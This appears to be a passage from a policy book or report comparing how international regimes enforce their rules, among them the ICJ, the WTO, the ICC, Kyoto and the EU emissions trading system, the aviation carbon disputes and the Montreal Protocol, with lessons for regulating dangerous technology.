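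If a state does not comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the other party go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" decide on measures to enforce the judgment. The council has never decided on such measures.

Nicaragua came closest to making the UN Security Council try to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. In 1984 it sued the United States for arming the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government, and for laying mines in its harbours. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction. When the judges disagreed, the United States stopped taking part in the case and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed compensation. Congress voted the contras another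 $100 million that year. In October, 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the council votes on settling it peacefully, but does not clearly extend that rule to enforcing judgments. The General Assembly also called for compliance, by 94 votes to 3, but its resolution had no legal effect. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991, and the United States never paid compensation.

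National courts are no substitute unless national law requires them to enforce the ICJ's rulings. In 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American courts had sentenced without anyone telling them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment had no force in American courts without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the 51, José Medellín, a few months later.

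In a 2004 book on the decisions of the International Court of Justice, Constanze Schulte found that states generally complied with final judgments but complied much less with the provisional orders the court issues while a case is running. Aloysius Llamzon reached a similar view of recent judgments in a 2007 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, even for cases in which the loser had contested the court's jurisdiction. Libya left the Aouzou strip within four months of the 1994 judgment awarding it to Chad. Nigeria took longer, but by 2008 it had handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon. Russia ignored a provisional order in March 2022 to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

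The good record partly reflects which disputes reach judgment, since states seldom consent to lawsuits over things they can't bear to lose. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued in 2004 that the court does best when both sides mainly need an agreed answer, as in a border dispute where either line is better than a war. A ruling that told a government to shut down a valuable weapons programme would be more like the Nicaragua case.

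### A trade dispute from complaint to retaliation

Every WTO member accepts the dispute system on joining, so no separate consent is needed, and the WTO can authorise retaliation to enforce its rulings. The longest-running example began in October 2004, when the United States complained that the European Union and four of its governments were subsidising the aircraft maker Airbus. The EU complained about American support for Boeing the same day.

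Under the rules, the two sides first have 60 days to talk. If the talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. The Airbus panel began in July 2005 and should have taken six to nine months, but it did not report until June 2010. The EU appealed to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges, which upheld the core of the ruling in May 2011. The loser then gets time to comply. In December 2011 the EU said it had complied. The United States disagreed, and a second round of panel and appeal lasted until May 2018, when the judges found that the EU was still breaking the rules.

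An arbitrator only then worked out how much retaliation to allow, based on the sales Boeing was losing. The award, in October 2019, was $7.5 billion a year, the largest in the WTO's history. The United States put a 10% tariff on European aircraft and 25% on other goods, including Scotch whisky, wine and cheese. The EU's case over Boeing ended a year later with an award of $3.99 billion a year, and the EU also imposed tariffs. In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend their tariffs for five years.

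The penalties brought both sides to a truce, but they came 15 years after the complaints. WTO retaliation also covers only continuing harm, so a government faces no penalty for the years before the award. In the deterrence condition *p* × *F* > *G*, detection (*p*) is almost certain, but the penalty (*F*) is zero while the case lasts. A government that profits from a breach therefore has a strong incentive to litigate slowly. This delay is tolerable for aircraft subsidies, but not for a technology that could do irreversible damage before the case ends.

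Retaliation also favours large economies. A tariff hurts foreign exporters in proportion to the market they lose, while the country that imposes it pays more for imports. American tariffs on $7.5 billion of goods affected winemakers across France. In 2000 Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU by $201.6 million a year in a dispute over bananas. But it bought too little from Europe for tariffs to do much damage, and much of what it did buy was machinery that its firms needed. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend European copyrights and other intellectual property as well. Ecuador never used this right, just as Antigua held back against the United States. Mexico proposed in 2002 that countries that win disputes should be able to sell their retaliation rights to a bigger member, but the other members did not take up the idea.

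A government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can now block the ruling by appealing. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling under appeal, and its Appellate Body has no judges left to hear one. Appointing appeal judges, unlike adopting a ruling, requires every WTO member to agree, and the United States blocked all new appointments from 2017. It complained that the judges overran their 90-day limit, created obligations that members had never accepted and treated their own past rulings as binding. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. Indonesia blocked a ruling by appealing in 2022, after losing to the EU over nickel exports, and the United States did the same in January 2023, after losing over steel and aluminium tariffs.

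In 2020 the EU, China and others set up a substitute for the WTO's vacant Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree to take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. By mid-2025, after Britain, Malaysia and Paraguay had joined, it covered 57 WTO members and more than half of world trade, but not the United States or India. It has decided few cases. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and in July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU against China over patent lawsuits. The EU has also passed a law that lets it retaliate when an opponent appeals to the vacant Appellate Body.

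Talks on restoring full appeals have gone badly. In 2022 trade ministers promised a fully working system by 2024. Negotiators missed that deadline, and their long draft left the question of appeals open. In 2025 members paused the talks and turned to a wider discussion of WTO reform to prepare for their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Any new regulator could avoid this problem, for example by letting judges stay in office until a majority elects their replacements.

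### The International Criminal Court

The ICC, which began work in 2002, tries individuals, so it avoids the question of how to punish a state. It covers genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. For the first three, it can try anyone who commits the crime on a member's territory, whatever their nationality. According to van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, the main US objection to the court is this jurisdiction over nationals of non-members, including American troops. A technology treaty could establish the same kind of jurisdiction over foreign companies that operate on its members' territory.

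The International Criminal Court may act only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely, a principle known as complementarity. It has judges, prosecutors and cells, but no police. Its president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN in November 2025 that warrants "cannot be executed without the cooperation of states", according to TRT World's *ICC urges member states to enforce arrest warrants for war criminals* (2025).

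The International Criminal Court's *The Court Today* (2024) counts 49 warrants by June 2024. States had carried out 21 of them, 20 suspects were at large, and the court had dropped seven cases because the suspects had died. The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* puts the total at over 60 warrants, with 32 people at large in early 2026. It also counts 13 convictions, some for witness tampering, and four acquittals. Two more suspects have arrived in The Hague since mid-2024, bringing the number of people arrested to at least 23, so fugitives outnumber arrests by roughly four to three.

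The backlog has grown partly because the court has sought the arrest of more senior people. It issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. In July 2025 it issued one for the Taliban's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, according to a report to the Assembly of States Parties, where the court's members meet. Such people rarely travel to countries that would arrest them. Secret warrants partly solve this problem. In July 2025 Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official at a Libyan prison, on a sealed warrant from the court, which had him in custody by December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action.

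### Refusals to arrest

Several members of the International Criminal Court have hosted wanted leaders without arresting them. African members repeatedly received Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, and Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in September 2024. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) covers the cases that followed. Benjamin Netanyahu spent four days in Hungary in April 2025, and Putin visited Tajikistan that October. Italy arrested a Libyan suspect, Osama Elmasry Njeem, in January 2025, but released him two days later and sent him home.

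When a member refuses to comply, the judges can formally find it non-compliant and refer the finding to the Assembly, or to the Security Council if the council sent the case to the court. The treaty attaches no penalty to the finding. Before the Hungarian and Tajik visits, the Assembly's president wrote to remind each government of its duties. Afterwards, Hungary's ambassador told the Assembly's steering committee that the warrant for Netanyahu was a political tool and not a legal act. The committee "took note", according to the minutes of the Assembly of States Parties (2025). Italy had to explain itself to the same committee in April 2026, according to Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy's non-compliance*.

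States may soon have a better excuse for not executing arrest warrants from the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Rome Statute requires a government to consult the court if it has a problem with a request, and in June 2026 the judges gave their fullest guidance so far on how that works. Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, considers whether a government could rely on this clause when it hosts a suspect for peace talks.

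The most prominent arrest so far on an International Criminal Court warrant took place in a country that had left the court. Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines in 2019, while he was president and the court's prosecutor was looking into killings in his war on drugs. The court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila and flew him to The Hague, where his trial opened on 30 November 2026. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had promised not to help the court, but his alliance with the Duterte family had since collapsed. Without the warrant, Marcos would have had nowhere to send his rival, but the arrest also required this change in Philippine politics.

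### Withdrawals and American sanctions

In July 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle the threat he said the International Criminal Court posed to American sovereignty. By late November seven countries had begun the year-long process of withdrawing from the court: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Chad, Venezuela, Nauru (now Naoero) and Tajikistan. They are still among its 125 members, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

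American pressure explains only some of these exits. Chad announced its decision four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership (Quell, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, 2026). The military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced theirs in 2025, complaining of selective justice. Tajikistan had its own grievance, since the court had criticised it in March for not arresting Putin. In September, President Trump called on every member to leave, but at first only Nauru did so. Hungary, which had given notice in 2025, reversed its decision after an election, and Ukraine joined in 2025. The court also keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed before an exit takes effect (ABC News, *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court*, 2026). On this point the ICC's treaty is much better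 designed than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let North Korea leave and keep its nuclear plants.

The sanctions are a more serious threat. The United States first targeted individuals, and has now sanctioned 13 current and former staff. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the whole court, and Rubio promised to dismantle it "piece by piece", as quoted in AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). American companies have until 7 April 2027 to end their dealings with the court, which stands to lose access to dollars, American banks and American technology. Naharnet's *Under sanctions from Washington, International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that payments to victims have already slowed, that a medical project for them is more than a year behind because a partner withdrew, and that the members had to move their annual meeting from New York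 to The Hague.

Some members want to offer concessions, such as giving up the power to prosecute sitting heads of state. Others want central banks to open accounts for the court, and the EU to forbid European firms to comply with American sanctions. On 7 December the members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate with non-members, mainly about lifting the sanctions. Van den Berg reports that the members did not adopt American demands to limit the court's powers.

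Through the sanctions, a powerful outsider is shutting out the court itself, which it can do because it controls services the court depends on. A technology regulator would have the same weakness if it paid its inspectors in dollars and kept its records on American servers.

### Does the court have only provisional authority?

*The International Criminal Court's Provisional Authority to Coerce* (2012), by Antonio Franceschet, a political scientist at the University of Calgary, offers a theory of the kind of power the ICC has. It starts from the UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which the Security Council set up in the 1990s and gave priority over national courts. The ICC has no such priority, even when the council refers a case to it.

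Antonio Franceschet's reasoning comes from Immanuel Kant, for whom coercion is legitimate when it upholds a system that secures everyone's rights. The state normally runs that system. If it commits atrocities or cannot stop them, the ICC may stand in for it, but only until the state can do its own job again. In Carnegie Council's *Antonio Franceschet on the International Criminal Court* (2012), he says the court therefore acts for the international community and for the people whose state has failed, not as the top of a global hierarchy or the agent of a world state. He thinks it should be judged by whether it helps restore a state that protects rights, and much less by whether it wins a particular trial.

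Franceschet's interviewer, John Tessitore, objected that the court itself decides whether a national system is good enough, which looks like hierarchy. Franceschet agreed, but said the hierarchy applies only in limited circumstances.

Libya fits his description well. The Security Council referred the country to the court in 2011, but two years later the judges let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, its former intelligence chief, at home. The outcome fits the theory less well, because a Libyan court sentenced al-Senussi to death in 2015 after a trial that UN officials criticised as unfair. Handing authority back to the state did not restore a system of rights.

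The International Criminal Court charged six prominent Kenyans over the violence that followed the 2007 election and rejected the government's request to try them in Kenya. Two of the accused then won election as president and deputy president. Prosecutors complained of missing evidence and frightened witnesses. Although the court had the final legal say over whether to proceed, all six cases ended without a conviction.

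In 2003 Uganda asked the International Criminal Court to investigate the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Joseph Kony. Franceschet points out that Uganda was able to try Kony but had failed to catch him. The court had no means of arresting him either, so it could offer only a trial, which Uganda could already provide.

These cases suggest that "provisional" covers two limits on the court. Legally, it must give way to a state that does its duty, and in practice, it cannot act unless a state provides police. Franceschet's theory justifies the legal limit, but the practical one explains most of the court's record. By his reasoning, the court's claim should be strongest against leaders whose own countries will never try them, such as Putin. Yet these are the leaders it is least able to reach, and the states that failed to arrest them, such as Mongolia and Hungary, had working police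 forces.

He could reply that lost cases are secondary. That is reasonable for a court whose main purpose is to uphold a principle, but it makes the theory hard to test, and a regulator that exists to prevent disasters could not make the same argument. Benjamin Schiff, writing in the same 2012 collection, was more worried about the gap between what the court is supposed to do and what it can do. According to Franceschet's summary, Schiff warned that this gap could lead the court to cause harm unintentionally. Colorio (2026) argues in *A polycentric system of international criminal justice* that the court is no longer the apex of international criminal justice and should coordinate national and regional prosecutions instead. The court would then rely even more on the states that already make its arrests.

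Franceschet's model is still useful for a technology regulator, because governments would more readily accept an international body that stepped in only when a national agency had failed. They would probably also insist on consenting to it first. *The Right to Punish* argues that state consent is the wrong test for courts that punish atrocities, because stopping atrocities is a moral duty, but a plausible test for institutions that states create for mutual advantage. A regulator of dangerous technology would arguably serve both a moral duty and mutual advantage. In either case, it would need to be able to act against a firm without relying on the national agency whose failure had brought it in.

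## Emissions trading under the Kyoto Protocol and in the European Union

The Kyoto Protocol and the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) both used tradable emission permits, which makes it possible to compare penalties on governments with penalties on firms. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 UN treaty, set emission limits for industrialised states. The EU ETS, which opened in 2005, puts a similar duty directly on power stations, factories and airlines. European governments relied on the EU ETS to help meet their Kyoto limits, but the two systems' penalties worked very differently.

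### How emissions trading works

The regulator sets a cap on the system's total emissions and issues allowances up to that amount, each permitting the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Firms receive some allowances free, buy others at auction and trade them among themselves. If an allowance costs €70, a plant that can cut a tonne for €40 will do so and sell its spare allowance, while a plant that would need €120 to cut a tonne will buy one. Total emissions stay within the cap, and the cuts happen where they cost least.

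The EU lowers its cap on emissions every year. It issued 1,386 million allowances for power, industry and shipping in 2024 and 1,185 million in 2026, according to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). The system covers about 40% of the EU's emissions. Auctions and other sales raised €38.8 billion in 2024, most of it for national budgets, so the system also works as a levy, though the regulators keep little of the revenue.

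Each plant follows a monitoring plan that its national authority has approved. Nearly all plants calculate their emissions from the fuel and materials they use, and 3.2% measure the gas continuously. The plant hires a private verifier, accredited by a national body, to check the figures. It sends the verified report to the authority by 31 March and surrenders one allowance for every tonne emitted by 30 September.

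Officials can easily catch a plant that surrenders too few allowances, because they only have to compare its allowances with its reported emissions. Checking whether the reported emissions are true is harder, and governments differ greatly in how closely they look. In 2024, Finnish officials analysed every plant's report in detail, while German officials analysed 27% and Swedish officials 5%, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). Eighteen countries inspected plants on site. Accreditation bodies across the whole system suspended only one verifier that year. The Commission interprets this as a sign that verifiers follow the rules, but light supervision would also lead to few suspensions.

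### Kyoto's penalties for states

Under the Kyoto Protocol, each industrialised state received a fixed number of emission units for 2008 to 2012, based mostly on its 1990 emissions. A state that emitted more than its units covered could buy units from other states, or credits from projects in developing countries.

A ten-member Enforcement Branch handled breaches. Its members served as individuals rather than as government delegates. No state had a veto, but decisions needed a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. Expert teams reviewed every country's figures and automatically referred serious problems to the branch, so no government had to accuse another. Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty require such an accusation, which is why none has ever taken place.

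The branch could suspend a country from trading if its emissions accounts were unreliable. A country that exceeded its limit had 100 days after the final review of its emissions to buy the missing units. If it was still short, it had to write a plan for returning to compliance, it lost the right to sell units, and its limit for the next period was cut by 1.3 tonnes for every tonne of excess.

This penalty amounted to a loan of emission units at 30% interest, with no enforceable deadline for repayment. The country could carry the debt forward again in the next period. It would also know the size of its debt while negotiating its next limit, so it could hold out for a looser one. The economist Scott Barrett made these objections before the protocol took effect. Losing the right to sell units meant little to a country that was short of them. The penalties were also legally weak, because the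 protocol required an amendment to make any penalty binding, and governments instead adopted them by an ordinary decision in 2005.

### The cases, and Canada's exit

Between 2008 and 2012 the branch took up cases against eight countries: Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. All of them concerned accounting rather than excess emissions. The first was against Greece, which the branch suspended from trading in April 2008 because reviewers doubted that it could produce reliable figures after moving the work to a new institution. Greece repaired its system and was trading again by November. Croatia's suspension lasted more than two years because the country insisted on adding 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 baseline, which the branch refused to allow.

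Suspending trading rights worked fairly well on the former communist countries. Their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990, leaving them with large surpluses of units that they wanted to sell while buyers such as Japan were still paying. They could regain their rights by hiring statisticians, which took Ukraine about five months and Romania about eleven.

Canada's first case before the branch ended just as mildly. Canada had been late in setting up its registry of units, and the branch dropped the case in June 2008 once the registry was running. But Canada was also emitting around 700 million tonnes a year, far more than the average of about 558 million it had promised, which was 6% below its 1990 level. Over five years, it would exceed its limit by roughly 700 million tonnes. At the rate of 1.3, it would have owed about 900 million, more than it emitted in a year.

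On 12 December 2011 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the country would leave the protocol. He estimated that staying and buying enough credits would cost about C$14 billion. The protocol allowed any party to withdraw at a year's notice, so Canada had left by 15 December 2012, two weeks before the period ended and long before anyone could have ruled on its emissions. Daniel Turp, a law professor, challenged the withdrawal in Canada's Federal Court and lost, and Canada received no penalty.

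Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in a 2016 article in *Climate Policy* that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol had met their limits, nine of them only by buying units or credits. The protocol's enforcement branch therefore never applied its main penalty. But the former communist countries could hardly have failed, and the United States, which would have found its limit hard to meet, never ratified the protocol. Canada's exit suggests that a country facing an expensive penalty would have left rather than accept it.

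Japan, Russia and New Zealand then declined limits for the second period, 2013 to 2020, and the amendment that created the period took legal effect on the period's last day. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states choose their own targets, and the committee that reviews compliance has no power to punish them.

### The EU's penalties for firms

A cement works cannot leave the EU ETS by giving a year's notice, as a state can with the Kyoto Protocol. If it surrenders too few allowances, its national authority fines it €100 for each tonne of emissions left uncovered, and it must still surrender the missing allowances. The fine rises with consumer prices.

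A plant that is 1,000 allowances short could comply on time for €72,850, at the price of €72.85 that S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* gives for 10 April 2026. If it misses the deadline, it pays a €100,000 penalty and still has to buy the allowances, for a total of €172,850 at the same price. (Inflation had raised the penalty to roughly €130 per allowance by the mid-2020s, so the actual total would be closer to €200,000.) By waiting a year, the plant gains only the interest on €72,850, or about €3,600 at 5%. Under the condition *p* × *F* > *G*, a €100,000 penalty deters the delay as long as the chance of paying it is above 4%, and for an openly short plant, payment is close to certain.

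The continuing debt also keeps the cap binding when the allowance price exceeds €100, as it briefly did in February 2023. If paying €100 released a firm from its duty, no firm would pay more than that for an allowance.

National authorities cannot waive or reduce the penalty for handing over allowances late. Two plants of the Swedish paper maker Billerud had enough allowances in their accounts in 2007 but missed the deadline, which the company blamed on an internal administrative failure. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Sweden still had to charge the full penalty, which was €40 a tonne at the time of the breach. Governments must also publish the names of offenders, and in eight countries managers can go to prison for some breaches.

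The EU's emissions trading system has much tougher enforcement than any regime run by a UN body. In the 2024 cycle, operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time, and shipping companies, which joined that year, did about as well. Authorities fined 31 of 8,704 plants for surrendering too few allowances. The Commission counts 36 penalties on plants for all breaches of their emissions obligations, totalling €476.5 million, an average of about €13 million each.

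The automatic fine has one weakness, which is that it does not cover under-reported emissions. The German sugar producer Nordzucker surrendered as many allowances as its verified report required, but officials later found that the reported figure was too low. In 2015 the EU's court held that the automatic fine does not apply in such a case and that each country must set its own penalty. Penalties for under-reporting therefore vary from country to country. Under-reporting is also much harder to detect than a failure to surrender enough allowances for the reported emissions.

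### Fraud, theft and a cap that was too high

The worst crimes in the EU's carbon market were tax frauds unrelated to emissions. In 2008 and 2009, gangs used allowances to steal value added tax (VAT), which a seller collects from the buyer and passes on to the government. Sales between firms in different EU countries carried no VAT, so a fraudster could buy 100,000 allowances abroad for €1.5 million, resell them in France at the same price plus 19.6% tax, and disappear with the €294,000 owed to the French treasury. Allowances suited this fraud better than the mobile phones that earlier gangs had used, because they need no physical transport and can be transferred in seconds. In December 2009, Europol, the EU's police agency, put the losses at about €5 billion and estimated that fraud made up as much as 90% of trading in some countries. Governments ended the fraud by exempting allowances from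 VAT or by making the buyer responsible for paying it.

Thieves also stole allowances. In November 2010 the cement company Holcim lost 1.6 million allowances from its account in Romania. Two months later hackers took about 475,000 from a Czech trader's account, emptying it, around the time a bomb threat cleared the registry's office in Prague. The Commission halted transfers across the EU for weeks. Each country ran its own registry at the time, and an allowance stolen from the least secure one was valid throughout the EU. In 2012 a single EU registry replaced them, with delays on transfers and a requirement that a second person approve them. The market has since grown to €777 billion a year. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, published by the EU's financial markets supervisor, ESMA, found no major concerns about the market's transparency.

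Issuing too many allowances did more harm to the climate policy than either crime. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government proposed the number of allowances for its own industry, and most were generous. The first verified figures, published in spring 2006, showed that firms had emitted about 4% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price fell from around €30 to less than half that within weeks, and to almost nothing by the end of 2007. By 2013, after the 2008 recession and an influx of cheap foreign credits, firms held some two billion spare allowances and the price was under €5.

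Most firms complied throughout those years because, as under the whaling convention, the limit required so little of them. The remedy was to take the decision about the limit away from the governments that had an interest in it. Since 2013 the EU has set one cap centrally, and since 2019 a reserve has absorbed part of any large surplus of allowances according to a fixed formula. The reserve will take in another 190 million allowances in the year to August 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*.

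Emissions from the power stations and factories in the EU's emissions trading system have halved since 2005. Cheaper renewable energy and slow industrial growth account for some of the fall, but nobody can say exactly how much. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the system had prevented more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2008 and 2016, even though prices were low for most of that time.

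### The airline dispute of 2012

In January 2012 the EU extended its system to every flight that took off from or landed in its territory, whatever the airline's nationality. Airlines owed allowances for the whole distance, so one flying from San Francisco to London needed them even for emissions over the United States. American airlines had sued to stop the extension, but the EU's court ruled against them in December 2011, reasoning that the EU may set conditions for using its airports. Airlines faced the same penalties as European factories, and one that kept refusing to comply could be banned from European airports.

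Foreign governments opposed the scheme as a whole rather than contesting individual penalties. China forbade its airlines to take part without official permission and, according to Airbus, held back orders for dozens of aircraft. In Moscow in February 2012, more than twenty countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. That September, the US Senate passed a bill to let the transport secretary prohibit American airlines from complying. On 12 November, the Commission proposed to charge only for flights within Europe, a concession known as "stop the clock". President Obama still signed the American bill two weeks later. By May 2013, eight Chinese and two Indian airlines had not filed emissions reports even for flights within Europe.

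The EU had a court ruling, a working penalty and control of airports that every large airline needs. Contrary to the theory of exclusion, these were not enough to enforce a carbon charge on long flights, because the airlines' governments could also exclude European firms from their markets. Airbus had more to lose from this than the EU stood to gain from the charge. A penalty on a foreign firm therefore works only while the firm's government stays out of the dispute.

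### CORSIA

The EU's official reason for stopping the clock was to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, time to agree on a global measure. In 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which has no cap. According to the German research institute SWP (2026), airlines may emit as much as they like but must offset emissions above a baseline of 85% of the 2019 level by buying credits from climate projects elsewhere.

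For now each airline's share depends on how far the whole sector is above the baseline:

credits owed = the airline's emissions on covered routes × (sector's emissions − baseline) / sector's emissions

If the sector emits 100 million tonnes against a baseline of 85 million, the fraction is 15%, and an airline that emits 2 million tonnes has to buy credits for 300,000 tonnes. Cutting its own emissions by a tenth would reduce that modest bill by only a tenth.

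ICAO cannot fine an airline that buys too few carbon credits under CORSIA, its offsetting scheme for international flights. It sets the standards, and each government has to write them into national law, choose a penalty and collect it from its own airlines. A government that does not want to apply a standard can notify ICAO that it will do something different. The United States set up a voluntary reporting programme in 2019. ICAO's founding treaty requires every member to close its airspace to an airline that defies a final ruling in a dispute between states, but nobody has used this sanction for CORSIA. Compliance cannot be judged yet because airlines have until January 2028 to hand over their first credits, which cover 2024 to 2026.

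CORSIA covers only routes between two participating states, and states could choose whether to join until the end of 2026. Euronews (2026) reported in June that, by an industry group's count, the scheme covers about 60% of carbon dioxide from international aviation.

### The EU tries again

European law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was in line with the Paris Agreement and whether its members accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If the answer was negative, the Commission had to propose a wider EU charge, as Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe* explains. The answer was negative, and on 17 July the Commission proposed to charge for departing flights from 2029, but only those to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, the largest airport in the middle of the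 EU. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA.

The radius brings in Istanbul and Dubai. It leaves out the United States and China, which did most to defeat the 2012 scheme, as well as India and Brazil. GreenAir News reports that China, India and Brazil have not joined CORSIA either, so neither scheme has covered flights there. T&E, a Brussels campaign group, calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that 47% of European aviation emissions would still face no carbon price. Aoife O'Leary, who runs the campaign group Opportunity Green, said the Commission had "given in to bullies", and noted that North Africa would have to pay despite its light traffic. The Commission presents the limit as a way of staying close to CORSIA until a new assessment in 2032. That may be sincere, but the Commission would have drawn much the same limit if its aim were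 to avoid the governments best able to retaliate.

The proposal's narrower scope has not ended opposition to it. ICAO (2026) objected on the day of the proposal that it would undermine and duplicate the only global measure. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned", although flights to the United States would be exempt. According to *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan* (Corry, 2026), Saudi Arabia, backed by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, demanded at an ICAO conference in Montréal that CORSIA remain the only scheme for international flights, and Türkiye warned about the cost to its airlines.

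The European Parliament and the member governments still have to approve the plan. Peter Liese, who is steering it through Parliament, has opposed charging for all departing flights. The exemption that began in 2012 runs only to 31 December 2026, but lawmakers aim to agree on the whole package in the first quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They have some time after the exemption ends, because under the yearly cycle airlines would not surrender allowances for 2027 flights until September 2028.

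## Exclusion from markets: the ozone treaty and the financial blacklist

Exclusion did not work for the European Union in the airline dispute, but it has worked better in two other regimes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cut non-parties off from trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments with no treaty, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks then treat customers there with more suspicion.

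### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. High in the atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Each party to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut its production and use of CFCs on a fixed timetable. A country that stayed outside would have had the same protection without making any cuts, and CFC factories could have moved there to supply other countries.

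The trade ban dealt with both problems. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop buying non-parties' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods that contained CFCs. A non-party could escape the ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

Scott Barrett, the economist who criticised Kyoto's penalties, explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how such a ban makes joining worthwhile. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country $10 million a year, and that it loses $100,000 a year for every party that stops trading with it. With 50 parties, staying out costs the country $5 million a year in lost trade, less than the $10 million it saves. Once membership passes 100, the lost trade exceeds the saving and the country does better to join. Each new party also makes staying out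 more expensive for the remaining countries. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so early members knew they would not be alone. Barrett also thought the threat to stop trading was believable, because carrying it out would keep members' production from moving abroad.

South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, partly to avoid the ban. Every UN member has since joined, so parties have seldom had to enforce the ban. They chose a similar measure for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which restricts trade with non-parties in the gases that replaced CFCs, starting in 2033.

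But the ozone treaty was also cheap relative to its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits to the country would have far exceeded the costs even if no other country had cut CFCs, so the trade ban was needed only to bring in reluctant countries.

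### Money first, suspension last

The ban was a weaker threat to China and India, which had large home markets and could make their own CFCs. Both refused to join until rich countries offered to pay. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Rich countries finance it through contributions based on the UN's scale of dues, not through a levy, and they share control of it equally with developing countries.

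A committee of ten parties deals with breaches. Another party or the treaty's secretariat can bring a case, and a government that expects to miss a target can report itself. The committee normally agrees a plan with the government and recommends technical or financial help. If that fails, a meeting of all the parties can issue a caution and, as a final step, suspend the government's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a party.

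Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production at the start of 1996. The parties supported financial help but asked for regular reports and restricted Russia's CFC exports to a few former Soviet states. Russia objected to the restrictions but still took money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, and from a group of donor governments to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. The managerial approach worked in this case, but Russia was short of money and wanted the funding.

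### CFC-11: a breach that showed up in the air

The protocol has no inspectors. Parties report their own figures, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Gas already in old buildings and refrigerators would keep leaking for decades, but less each year.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres, and other gases in the same air, suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

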